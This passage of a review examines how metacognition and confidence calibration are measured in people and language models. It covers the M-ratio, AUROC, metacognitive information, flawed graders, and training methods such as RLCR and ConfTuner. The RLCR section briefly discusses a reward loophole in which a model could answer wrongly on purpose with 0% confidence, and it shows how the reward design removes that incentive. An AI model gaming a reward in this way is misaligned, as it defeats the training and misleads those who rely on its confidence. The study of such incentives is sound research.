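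| Measure | Change on an easier task | Change with higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| M-ratio (meta-d′ / d′) | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Gamma / expected gamma | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Division removes most of the dependence on task performance, but subtraction overcorrects. AUROC also rose with higher confidence, although Fleming and Lau describe it as unaffected by bias in theory. Meta-uncertainty looks good in the table, perhaps partly because it is noisy, and noise shrinks effects measured this way.

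There is much less evidence on response bias, the tendency to prefer one answer. Rahnev found only one suitable dataset, in which the experimenters changed the payoffs and the odds to push ten people toward one answer or the other. None of the measures changed significantly, but ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Reliability was good within a session and poor between days. When Rahnev computed each measure separately from odd and even trials, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.42 on average with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. But the M-ratio's reliability from one day to another was only 0.42 even with 400 trials, compared with 0.84 for d′. The unadjusted measures were more reliable, possibly because they partly measure task performance, which is more stable. Low reliability is a serious problem for ranking people by metacognitive ability, but less of a problem for a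 before-and-after comparison, which depends on precision and doesn't need people to differ from one another.

Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default, with meta-noise as a check because higher confidence moves the two measures in opposite directions. He advises at least 100 trials per person and a task easy enough for d′ to exceed 1, since d′ is the ratio's denominator and the ratio becomes unstable when d′ is near zero. Mixing difficulty levels can inflate the M-ratio, so a value above or below 1 does not by itself show that evidence was gained or lost. Most of the measures also require a two-choice task, which limits their use on language models.

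### A trial of confidence training

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) tested whether feedback could raise people's metacognitive efficiency. The 61 participants in their analysis completed ten online sessions: a test, eight training sessions of 270 trials each, and a final test. During training they judged which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A program kept adjusting the brightness so that everyone stayed close to 75% correct. The two tests also included a memory task that nobody had trained on.

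Participants received points after every 27 trials. In the experimental group of 29, the points depended on how well confidence matched correctness, calculated as one minus the Brier score. The other 32 participants, an active control group, did the same tasks and gave the same ratings, but their points depended on the difficulty level they reached. Practice, attention or payment could improve both groups, so only an extra gain in the experimental group counts as evidence for the training.

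Task sensitivity, d′, did not change significantly in either group. The logarithm of the M-ratio rose more in the experimental group than in the control group (F(1,59) = 6.96, p = 0.011). (F compares the size of an effect with the unexplained variation among participants.) The same comparison gave F(1,59) = 49.35 for mean confidence and 38.07 for the calibration score that determined the points. These values imply that the difference between the groups' changes accounted for about 11% of the relevant variation in the M-ratio, 46% in mean confidence and 39% in the calibration score. The training therefore had a much clearer effect on how high the ratings were than on how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The calibration result was partly due to the control group's score getting worse.

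Carpenter and colleagues tested whether higher confidence alone could explain the rise in the M-ratio. When they simulated this by raising the confidence ratings from the first test, the calibration score improved but the M-ratio fell. They also noted that confidence jumped in the first training session, whereas the M-ratio seemed to climb over several sessions. They concluded from this that the training had improved introspection. The improvement in the calibration score carried over to the memory task, but it was unclear from the data whether the improvement in the M-ratio did too.

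### The re-examination

In their preregistration *Role of feedback on metacognitive training* (2020), de Gardelle, Faivre and colleagues identified two problems with the trial, one with the rewards and one with the instructions. The initial test offered no points for performance, so the rewards started at the same time as the training. The meaning of the confidence scale also changed. In the initial test, 1 meant "very low confidence", which most people would take to mean a guess, with a 50% chance of being right between two options. In training, the experimental group learned that 1 meant a 0% chance of being right, so they should choose it only when certain they were wrong.

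The change of scale made it profitable to give higher ratings. Take a person who is right 75% of the time and gives every answer the same rating. The scoring rule then yields these average rewards on the original training scale and on the corrected scale that the same team later used:

| Rating | Original meaning | Average reward | Corrected meaning | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
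| 2 | 33% | 0.64 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.81 | 83% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |

On the original scale, someone who switched from always answering 2 to always answering 3 would gain 0.17 points per trial without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones any better. The same switch would earn no extra points on the corrected scale. Comparison with the active control group could not reveal this problem, because that group's points did not depend on confidence and its scale never changed.

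In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) first reanalysed the original data. If practice with feedback improves efficiency, the experimental group's M-ratio should grow more than the control group's during the training sessions. From the first training session to the last, it did not grow significantly more (p = 0.49). The groups had already diverged between the initial test and the first training session (p = 0.035). In the experimental group, confidence rose abruptly between the last five trials of the initial test and the first five trials of training, too soon for extended practice to be the cause. Over all eight training sessions, however, the data were 2.5 times as likely if the groups had developed differently as if they had not, which is weak evidence that training had some effect.

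The team then repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and a scale that ran from 50% to 100%. The M-ratio of the 18 new participants improved no more than that of the original control group. The Bayes factor was 0.17, which means that the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. A preregistered rule allowed the team to stop collecting data once the evidence in either direction exceeded five to one, which happened at the first check. The study was small, and 51 of the 69 people who finished the first session dropped out or failed the inclusion criteria. The comparison was not randomised, since the control group came from the earlier trial. The new participants also started with a somewhat higher M-ratio, so they may have had less room to improve.

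The higher confidence did reappear. The new participants were about as confident during training as the original experimental group and more confident than the control group, even though their scale no longer favoured high ratings in the same way. Rouy and colleagues cautiously attribute this to the rewards. They also suggest that higher confidence raised the M-ratio in the original trial, which contradicts the simulation by Carpenter and colleagues but fits the small positive effect that Rahnev found in real ratings. The direction of the effect may depend on how people shift their ratings, but neither study settles this. The training clearly changed how people used the scale, but the evidence that it helped them recognise their own errors is weak.

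### Designing a fair trial

Combined scores such as the Brier score cannot distinguish these two changes, so a trial needs to report confidence bias separately from efficiency. Haddara and Rahnev did this in an experiment that randomly assigned 443 people to receive feedback after every answer or no feedback. The M-ratio was 0.73 with feedback and 0.75 without it, and a second experiment with 75 people found no gain in metacognitive sensitivity after seven days. But feedback helped people match their overall confidence to their performance. Across participants, the correlation between d′ and mean confidence was 0.27 with feedback and 0.006 without, although this advantage disappeared on a similar task with coloured circles. The feedback was on the answers and not the confidence ratings, so these experiments don't directly test Carpenter and colleagues' method.

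Holding task performance constant also keeps researchers from mistaking better task performance for better metacognition. In the seven-day experiment, the difficulty stayed fixed after an initial adjustment, and d′ rose in both groups as people practised. Unadjusted measures such as AUROC would tend to rise with it. Carpenter and colleagues avoided this by making the images harder to tell apart as people improved. Researchers who cannot adjust the difficulty can use the M-ratio, but Rahnev found its correction for task performance to be slightly too strong.

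An active control group is most informative when researchers report each group's change as well as the difference between the changes. Kramer (2023), in *Face matching and metacognition*, gave 220 people either a course on comparing facial features or an unrelated course on resolving conflicts. The difference between the groups' changes in d′ was significant, but only because the control group got worse while the trained group stayed about the same. The training showed no benefit for metacognition. The re-examination by Rouy and colleagues adds the requirement that the rewards and the meaning of the confidence scale be the same in the initial and final tests.

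Other training methods may still work. In *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues combined 46 articles on many kinds of training and found an average gain in metacognitive efficiency of 0.619 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. However, they included trials without random assignment, and averaging cannot remove flaws in the individual trials, such as a changed confidence scale.

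## Scores adjusted for task performance, applied to language models

Researchers who train a language model usually test it on the same questions before and after training, whereas Carpenter and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of their test. If the training also raises the model's accuracy, its discrimination score can change for that reason alone, and the researchers may report better self-judgement when the model has only become better at the task.

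How AUROC changes as accuracy rises depends on the task. With two possible answers, AUROC should rise too, as it does for signal detection theory's ideal observers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that, in this case, measured metacognition may be high by accident if the task happens to be easy. With open questions, AUROC may fall instead, for a reason given in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026). A weak model makes many crude errors, usually with low confidence, so they are easy to separate from its right answers. A stronger model's remaining errors are mostly near misses that it had good reason to be confident about.

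### Three models on two-choice tasks

Meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, requires a task with two possible answers. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three such tasks to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. With each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Every sentence started a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task, where errors were rare, and 10,000 in each of the others.

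| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

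For a model with no preference for either answer, a d′ of 3.24 corresponds to about 95% correct and a d′ of 1.24 to about 73%. All nine M-ratios were clearly below 1. Under Fleming and Lau's interpretation, 10% to 35% of the evidence behind the answers was missing from the confidence ratings.

GPT-5 best illustrates why the adjustment matters. Its M-ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 and did not differ significantly between tasks, but its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. If training raised d′ by the same amount on a single task, from 2.31 to 3.24, a paper could report an AUROC gain of about 0.15 even though efficiency had not changed. Over the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. AUROC and M-ratio can also lead to opposite conclusions. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio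 (0.69 against 0.77).

When Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed. They agreed even for the missing "the", where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other models, but this was partly luck, because GPT-5 also had the highest M-ratio. If GPT-5's M-ratio had been the lowest of the three, its much higher d′ could have hidden this in the AUROC scores.

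Coarse ratings probably contributed to the low AUROCs, along with task performance. On the missing "the" task, Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings, so in most pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both had the same rating. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 and a fine-grained scale would have an AUROC of about 0.64, compared with Mistral's 0.55. Training a model to use more of the scale could therefore raise AUROC without changing meta-d′. Users would still benefit, since finer ratings would let them choose more precisely which answers to check.

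### Attaching a risk to one answer

The second experiment used the same tasks without confidence ratings. The prompt either described one of the two answers as high-risk or did not mention risk. A model that takes its uncertainty into account should give the risky answer only when the evidence for it is strong. In signal detection theory, that means moving the response criterion, c, away from the risky answer.

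GPT-5 shifted its criterion a lot. On the speech-or-writing task, its criterion was −0.13 with no mention of risk, −1.21 when one answer was risky, and 1.00 when the other was. At a d′ of 2.3, moving the criterion from 0 to 1 lowers the false-alarm rate from 13% to 2% and the hit rate from 87% to 56%. Mistral's criterion shifted less, and DeepSeek's sometimes shifted very little, ranging only from 0.14 to 0.31 on the first task.

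A model could also produce a shift like this by avoiding the risky answer at random, regardless of the evidence. But this would lower d′. If a model with a d′ of 2.3 switched 30% of its risky answers at random, its d′ would fall to about 1.6. In 23 of the 27 comparisons between risk conditions, Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d′, which suggests that the models mostly switched their borderline answers. Three of the four exceptions involved GPT-5, the model that moved its criterion furthest, so this conclusion is less secure for that model.

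### A small medical test and a conversion method

Adjusted scores need many errors as well as many trials. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 fictional patient descriptions and asked models to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. Using three versions of the prompt gave 135 trials, of which 108 had a right answer. GPT-4.1-nano got 93.5% of those right and had an AUROC of 0.876, but that AUROC depends on only seven errors, five of them in Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence. Nazzal sensibly treated the M-ratio as exploratory.

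GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same cases, so there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones and its AUROC was undefined. AUROC would also become undefined in a training study if the intervention removed the last few errors. Nazzal suggests using harder cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can provide far more two-choice trials. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) pairs the correct option with each wrong option, then repeats every pair in the opposite order. It calculates d′ from the model's answers and fits a second d′ to the model's confidence ratings, assuming that accuracy always rises with confidence. The ratio of the two is very similar to the M-ratio. It averaged 0.55 for GPT-4, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for LLaMA2-70B across eight datasets and three ways of obtaining confidence.

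Wang and colleagues argue that the method separates metacognition from task performance because GPT-3.5's score hardly changed across datasets, with a standard deviation of less than 1% of the mean, compared with 29% to 73% for AUROC. But stability is weak evidence, since a formula that always returned the same number would be perfectly stable. The figures are also hard to believe. The business-ethics dataset has 100 questions, so it provides at most 600 two-choice trials, whereas Servajean and Servajean's M-ratios were often uncertain by about ±0.06 even with 10,000 trials. Chance alone should have produced more variation than Wang and colleagues report. Values between 0.5 and 1 also cannot have a standard deviation of 73% of their mean, so some of the AUROCs must have been far below chance. Converting the questions is a useful idea, but this test doesn't establish that the resulting score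 works.

### Cacioli's first error: an M-ratio for open questions

Cacioli's study of four small open models is the most instructive case because Cacioli found two measurement errors and published a corrected version each time. The models were Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned forms, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. They answered every question at seven temperatures (the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output), giving 224,000 answers in total. The confidence signal was a token confidence, the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

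The first version, from March 2026, compared the models by M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. But d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart, and an open question such as "In which English county was Henry 1st born?" does not present two kinds. The analysis therefore treated right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus and confidence levels as the responses. The resulting d′ measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which is also what meta-d′ measures, so the ratio stayed near 1 whatever the model's ability.

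The remaining differences between models came mostly from the shapes of their confidence distributions. In some models, confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones, and in others it varied less. When Cacioli ranked the models by the ratio of these two spreads, the order was almost the same as by M-ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The M-ratio had been measuring the difference in spread, so the study's original conclusion about which models were most efficient had no basis.

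### Metacognitive information

The second version, dated 15 July 2026, replaced the M-ratio with metacognitive information, the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that knowing the confidence removes. It belongs to a family of measures that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 2023. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

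It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. If a is the overall accuracy, and group k contains nₖ of the n answers and has accuracy aₖ, then

Metacognitive information = [H(a) − Σₖ (nₖ / n) · H(aₖ)] / H(a)

The discriminating model from the earlier example stated 90% confidence in 50 answers and got 45 right, and stated 30% confidence in another 50 and got 15 right. Without the confidence ratings, the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is H(0.6) = 0.971 bits. Within the two confidence groups, it is H(0.9) = 0.469 and H(0.3) = 0.881 bits, which average 0.675. Knowing the confidence therefore removes 0.296 bits of uncertainty, which is the model's metacognitive information. The constant forecaster has only one group, so it scores 0.

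The formula uses the groups but not their confidence values. A model that stated 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 30% would get the same score, so the measure, like AUROC, doesn't reflect calibration. Unlike AUROC, it also doesn't reflect whether the more accurate group has the higher confidence. If the model stated 30% for the better group and 90% for the worse one, its AUROC would drop from 0.81 to 0.19, but its metacognitive information would still be 0.30. Cacioli guarded against this by checking that accuracy rose steadily with confidence for every model on both datasets.

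Chance inflates the score, for much the same reason that it inflates ECE. Cacioli sorted answers into eight confidence groups, which will differ somewhat in accuracy even when confidence is unrelated to correctness. With 100 answers, such confidence would score about 0.05 on average. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, which removes any real link with correctness, recalculated the score each time, and subtracted the average from the original score. The correction is only about 0.001 with 5,000 answers, but it would matter in a study as small as Nazzal's.

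The new measure ranked the four models on TriviaQA in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Mistral had the lowest accuracy (42.7%) and the highest metacognitive information (0.328), while Gemma had the highest accuracy (60.0%) and the lowest metacognitive information (0.143). Cacioli interpreted this result cautiously because there were only four models, and the more accurate models' remaining errors might have been harder to detect.

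### The second error: a grader that penalised long answers

The real explanation was largely the grader, which required each reply to match an accepted answer exactly or very closely. A full sentence that contained the right answer could therefore count as wrong, and some models write much longer replies than others. In the third version of the paper, Cacioli corrected the grades by also accepting longer replies that contained a right answer. This closed about half of the gap between the models' accuracy under the grader and their accuracy under human checks, and it halved the difference in that gap between models.

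*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier paper that used the data from three of the four models, had already reported that the grader often marked right answers wrong. A human check of 1,200 grades found a missed-match rate of 30.1%. Cacioli argued that this would not affect the order of the conditions, because the same questions produced the same wordy answers at every temperature. That argument may be reasonable when comparing one model across temperatures, but it does not hold between models, because a wordy model loses more correct answers than a terse one.

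The correction changed Mistral's results the most. On history questions, its metacognitive information fell from 0.31 to 0.19, while the other three models' scores changed by 0.02 or less. Mistral's longer replies may have had lower token probabilities, in which case its confidence partly predicted which replies the grader would reject.

With the new grades, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information changed from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and it was 0.00 on Natural Questions. Four models in random order would produce −0.80 or lower one time in six, so Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse link. Several other findings survived:

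- The models still differed a good deal. The highest metacognitive information was 1.98 times the lowest, and Gemma came last on both datasets.
- Subject mattered within each model. Science and technology was now the weakest subject for all four, whereas before the correction Gemma's weakest had been geography. The claim that arts and literature was always the strongest did not survive, because the earlier table had left out popular culture and sport.
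- Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but barely changed metacognitive information in three of the models. In the base version of Llama-3, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.
- Models with more metacognitive information gained more accuracy when they withheld their least confident answers. The two rankings now matched exactly.

Even these results are provisional, because in a further blind check of 630 replies from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected grader still rejected were right, and this rate varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. A training study can have the same problem if training changes the length of the model's answers, because the grader's error rate may then differ before and after training.

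### Whether AUROC is enough

Servajean and Servajean recommend using meta-d′ whenever the task allows it, and otherwise being cautious about comparing conditions with different task performance. Some researchers apply meta-d′ to open questions by relabelling the answers as right or wrong, but Servajean and Servajean warn that its assumptions may then fail. Liu and colleagues also consider the extension to open-ended text a weak point of these methods.

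The case for AUROC rests partly on a failed training experiment. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had its lowest M-ratio on science questions, then trained it on 651 examples designed to raise its confidence in correct science answers. The gap in token confidence between right and wrong answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d′ for science did not improve. It went from 0.66 to 0.54, a change far too uncertain to call a decline.

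While looking for the reason, Cacioli noticed that the original diagnosis used a compressed version of the model and the final test used a more precise number format. He ran the untrained model in both formats on the same 3,000 questions. The M-ratio for arts questions was 0.61 in the compressed format and 1.54 in the more precise one, and the M-ratio rankings of the four subjects in the two formats had a correlation of zero. The AUROC ranking was the same in both formats. Cacioli concluded that AUROC was the safer choice for diagnosis.

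The experiment is weak evidence against the M-ratio in general. It used open questions, for which Cacioli later rejected the M-ratio, and every d′ was below 1, where Rahnev found the ratio unstable. The number format may not have been the main cause, because changing the questions while keeping the same compressed format was enough to move science from the lowest M-ratio of any subject, 0.79 in the original diagnosis, to the highest, 1.35.

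AUROC and scores adjusted for task performance often rank models the same way. In Cacioli's corrected study, AUROC and metacognitive information put the four models in the same order on both datasets, and he notes that AUROC would have supported the same conclusions. AUROC is also adequate for a before-and-after comparison on the same questions if accuracy barely changes. Accuracy barely changed in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment on TriviaQA, so it cannot explain the gain in AUROC there.

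The choice of score matters more when training changes accuracy substantially. On a two-choice task with enough errors, the M-ratio can show whether discrimination improved by more than the better performance would explain. There is no equivalent for open questions, where metacognitive information adjusts for the share of right answers but not for how hard the remaining errors are to detect. When the discriminating model takes the easier test from the earlier example, stating 90% confidence for 80 answers and 30% for 20, its metacognitive information falls from 0.30 to 0.27, although each confidence level is just as reliable as before. A change of that size after training could reflect a change in the mix of questions the model finds easy and hard, a change in its self-judgement, or both.

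## Training and prompting experiments and the gains they report

Most experiments on improving a model's confidence estimates report ECE and AUROC without adjusting for task performance. The reported gains can be large, such as a fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 or from 0.75 to 0.04. How to interpret them depends on the model used for comparison and on what else the training changed.

### A reward for right answers and honest confidence

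Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the model's stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With y as the grade (1 or 0) and c as the stated confidence,

Reward = y − (c − y)²

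A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

The formula seems to leave a loophole. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and escape any penalty. But if an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected squared error is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so

Expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

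The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and it is then p². A deliberate error has p = 0 and gets no reward, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.09 on average. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right.

This result needs both parts of the reward. With the squared error alone, the honest attempt would lose 0.21 on average and the deliberate error would lose nothing. The log score can't replace the squared error, because an honest attempt would then have a negative expected reward unless its chance of being right exceeded about 65%. On harder questions, the deliberate error would have the higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues note that the guarantee extends only to bounded proper scoring rules, and the log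 score is unbounded.

Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the dataset mixes with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the text often lacked the answer. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. A program counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

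The comparison models were the untrained model and one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which was asked to state its confidence only at test time. For the second model's answers, the researchers also tried four other sources of confidence: two classifiers, each a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict correctness; a linear probe; and the average probability of the answer tokens. The out-of-domain figures are averages over six datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

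| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, out of domain | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, out of domain | Brier, HotpotQA | Brier, out of domain | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL, stated confidence | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL, classifier (log loss) | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
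| Ordinary RL, classifier (Brier loss) | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary RL, probe | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary RL, answer probability | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR has an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary model's stated confidence. The ordinary model's ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, and its AUROC is 0.50, as expected from a model that claims 100% confidence in nearly every answer. This baseline is easy to beat, because even assigning every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would remove the calibration error.

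The table also qualifies the paper's statement that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose by 23 points while the model kept expressing certainty in its answers. ECE got worse only on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed.

RLCR has a small advantage over the better classifier on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.03 against 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.22, and it uses one model instead of two. Its out-of-domain result is more impressive, with an AUROC of 0.68 when no other method exceeded 0.60. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that its out-of-domain ECE of 0.21 is still high. They also checked whether the model's confidence in different answers to the same question added up to more than 100%, which is inconsistent when only one answer can be right. The totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded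 it on unfamiliar data.

In mathematics, the classifiers did at least as well as RLCR. After training on 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection, RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10 on three maths datasets, compared with 0.26 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. A warm-up on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but lowered its out-of-domain accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%.

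RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty. Giving the ordinary model the same instructions at test time lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the written analysis. Most of the gain therefore came from training with the new reward, although that training included the written analysis throughout.

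### Extending the reward

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second number, r, its confidence that the reasoning is sound. When the answer is right, they subtract a multiple of (c − r)² from RLCR's reward, which penalises a gap between the two numbers. When the answer is wrong, they subtract a multiple of r², which penalises confidence in reasoning that led to an error.

The additional penalties make it profitable to understate confidence. If both multiples are 1, the expected reward is highest at

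c = p / [1 + p(1 − p)]

A model with a 60% chance of being right would then do best by stating about 48%. Smaller multiples have a smaller effect. Stating less confidence lowers ECE wherever a model is still overconfident, so this effect could explain part of the method's gain.

The results are consistent with that explanation for two of the three models. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on Big-Math with RLCR and with RL-ARC. On six datasets outside mathematics, ECE was 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC, but AUROC was 0.54 with both. A Llama model showed the same pattern, with ECE falling from 0.28 with RLCR to 0.19 with RL-ARC and AUROC staying at 0.64. On Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC also improved AUROC over RLCR, from 0.66 to 0.69 out of domain and from 0.76 to 0.83 in mathematics. RL-ARC also recovered much of the accuracy that RLCR had lost relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. In mathematics,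 Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 56.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.5% with RL-ARC.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* addresses a different obstacle, which is that a model's stated confidence is already concentrated on a few values before training starts. RLCR's training algorithm samples several responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every response states 95%, the confidence term is the same for any two equally correct responses, so nothing moves the model towards 60%, even when stating 60% would earn a higher reward.

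### Training on every possible percentage

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, get round part of this problem by using the probabilities of all the reports that the model could have made. The model answers a question and begins its confidence statement. The researchers then read off the probability qᵢ of each whole number i from 0 to 100 and compute

Loss = Σᵢ qᵢ · (i/100 − y)²

The loss is the average Brier score over the model's possible reports, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "20" a probability of 0.3. The loss is then 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.58. Training shifts probability towards the lower number. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance of being right.

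The method needs only one graded answer per question, so training takes little compute. It used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes, whereas SaySelf, an earlier method that estimates confidence from repeated answers, used 9 million sampled responses. The researchers retrained SaySelf and LACIE, a method based on preferences between confident and hesitant replies, on the same three models.

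| Model | HotpotQA ECE, untrained | SaySelf | LACIE | ConfTuner | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The same procedure almost eliminated Llama's calibration error but left Qwen with an ECE of 0.42. The proof shows which report is optimal, but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Qwen's remaining error may arise because the loss still has little effect on a number whose starting probability is close to zero, so a model that concentrates its probability on a few numbers would change slowly. Testing only one of these models would have shown a gain of either 0.44 or 0.21, depending on the model. On four datasets outside the training domain, the average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13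 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen and from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral.

Li and colleagues also asked the Llama model to express its uncertainty in ordinary language and had GPT-4o translate the wording into a percentage. Over all five datasets, ECE was 0.15 for ConfTuner and 0.19 for the untrained model, compared with 0.11 and 0.28 when the models gave percentages themselves. The gain was smaller with words (0.04 rather than 0.17) mainly because the untrained model was much better calibrated in words than in numbers.

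### Learning from answer consistency

Agreement between a model's sampled answers overstates their accuracy, so Steyvers and colleagues convert it into accuracy before using it as the target confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with up to ten options, answers that came up eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time, so their target would be about 0.35.

They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on 2,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K (school maths problems) and 800 from TriviaQA, both separately and combined. The results for GPT-4.1-mini before and after training were:

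| Test set | Training set | Accuracy | AUROC | Metacognitive information | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.61 → 0.05 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.05 → 0.27 | 0.41 → 0.08 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | All three | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.10 → 0.13 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
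| LegalBench (law) | All three | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.01 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA | All three | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.19 | 0.10 → 0.18 |

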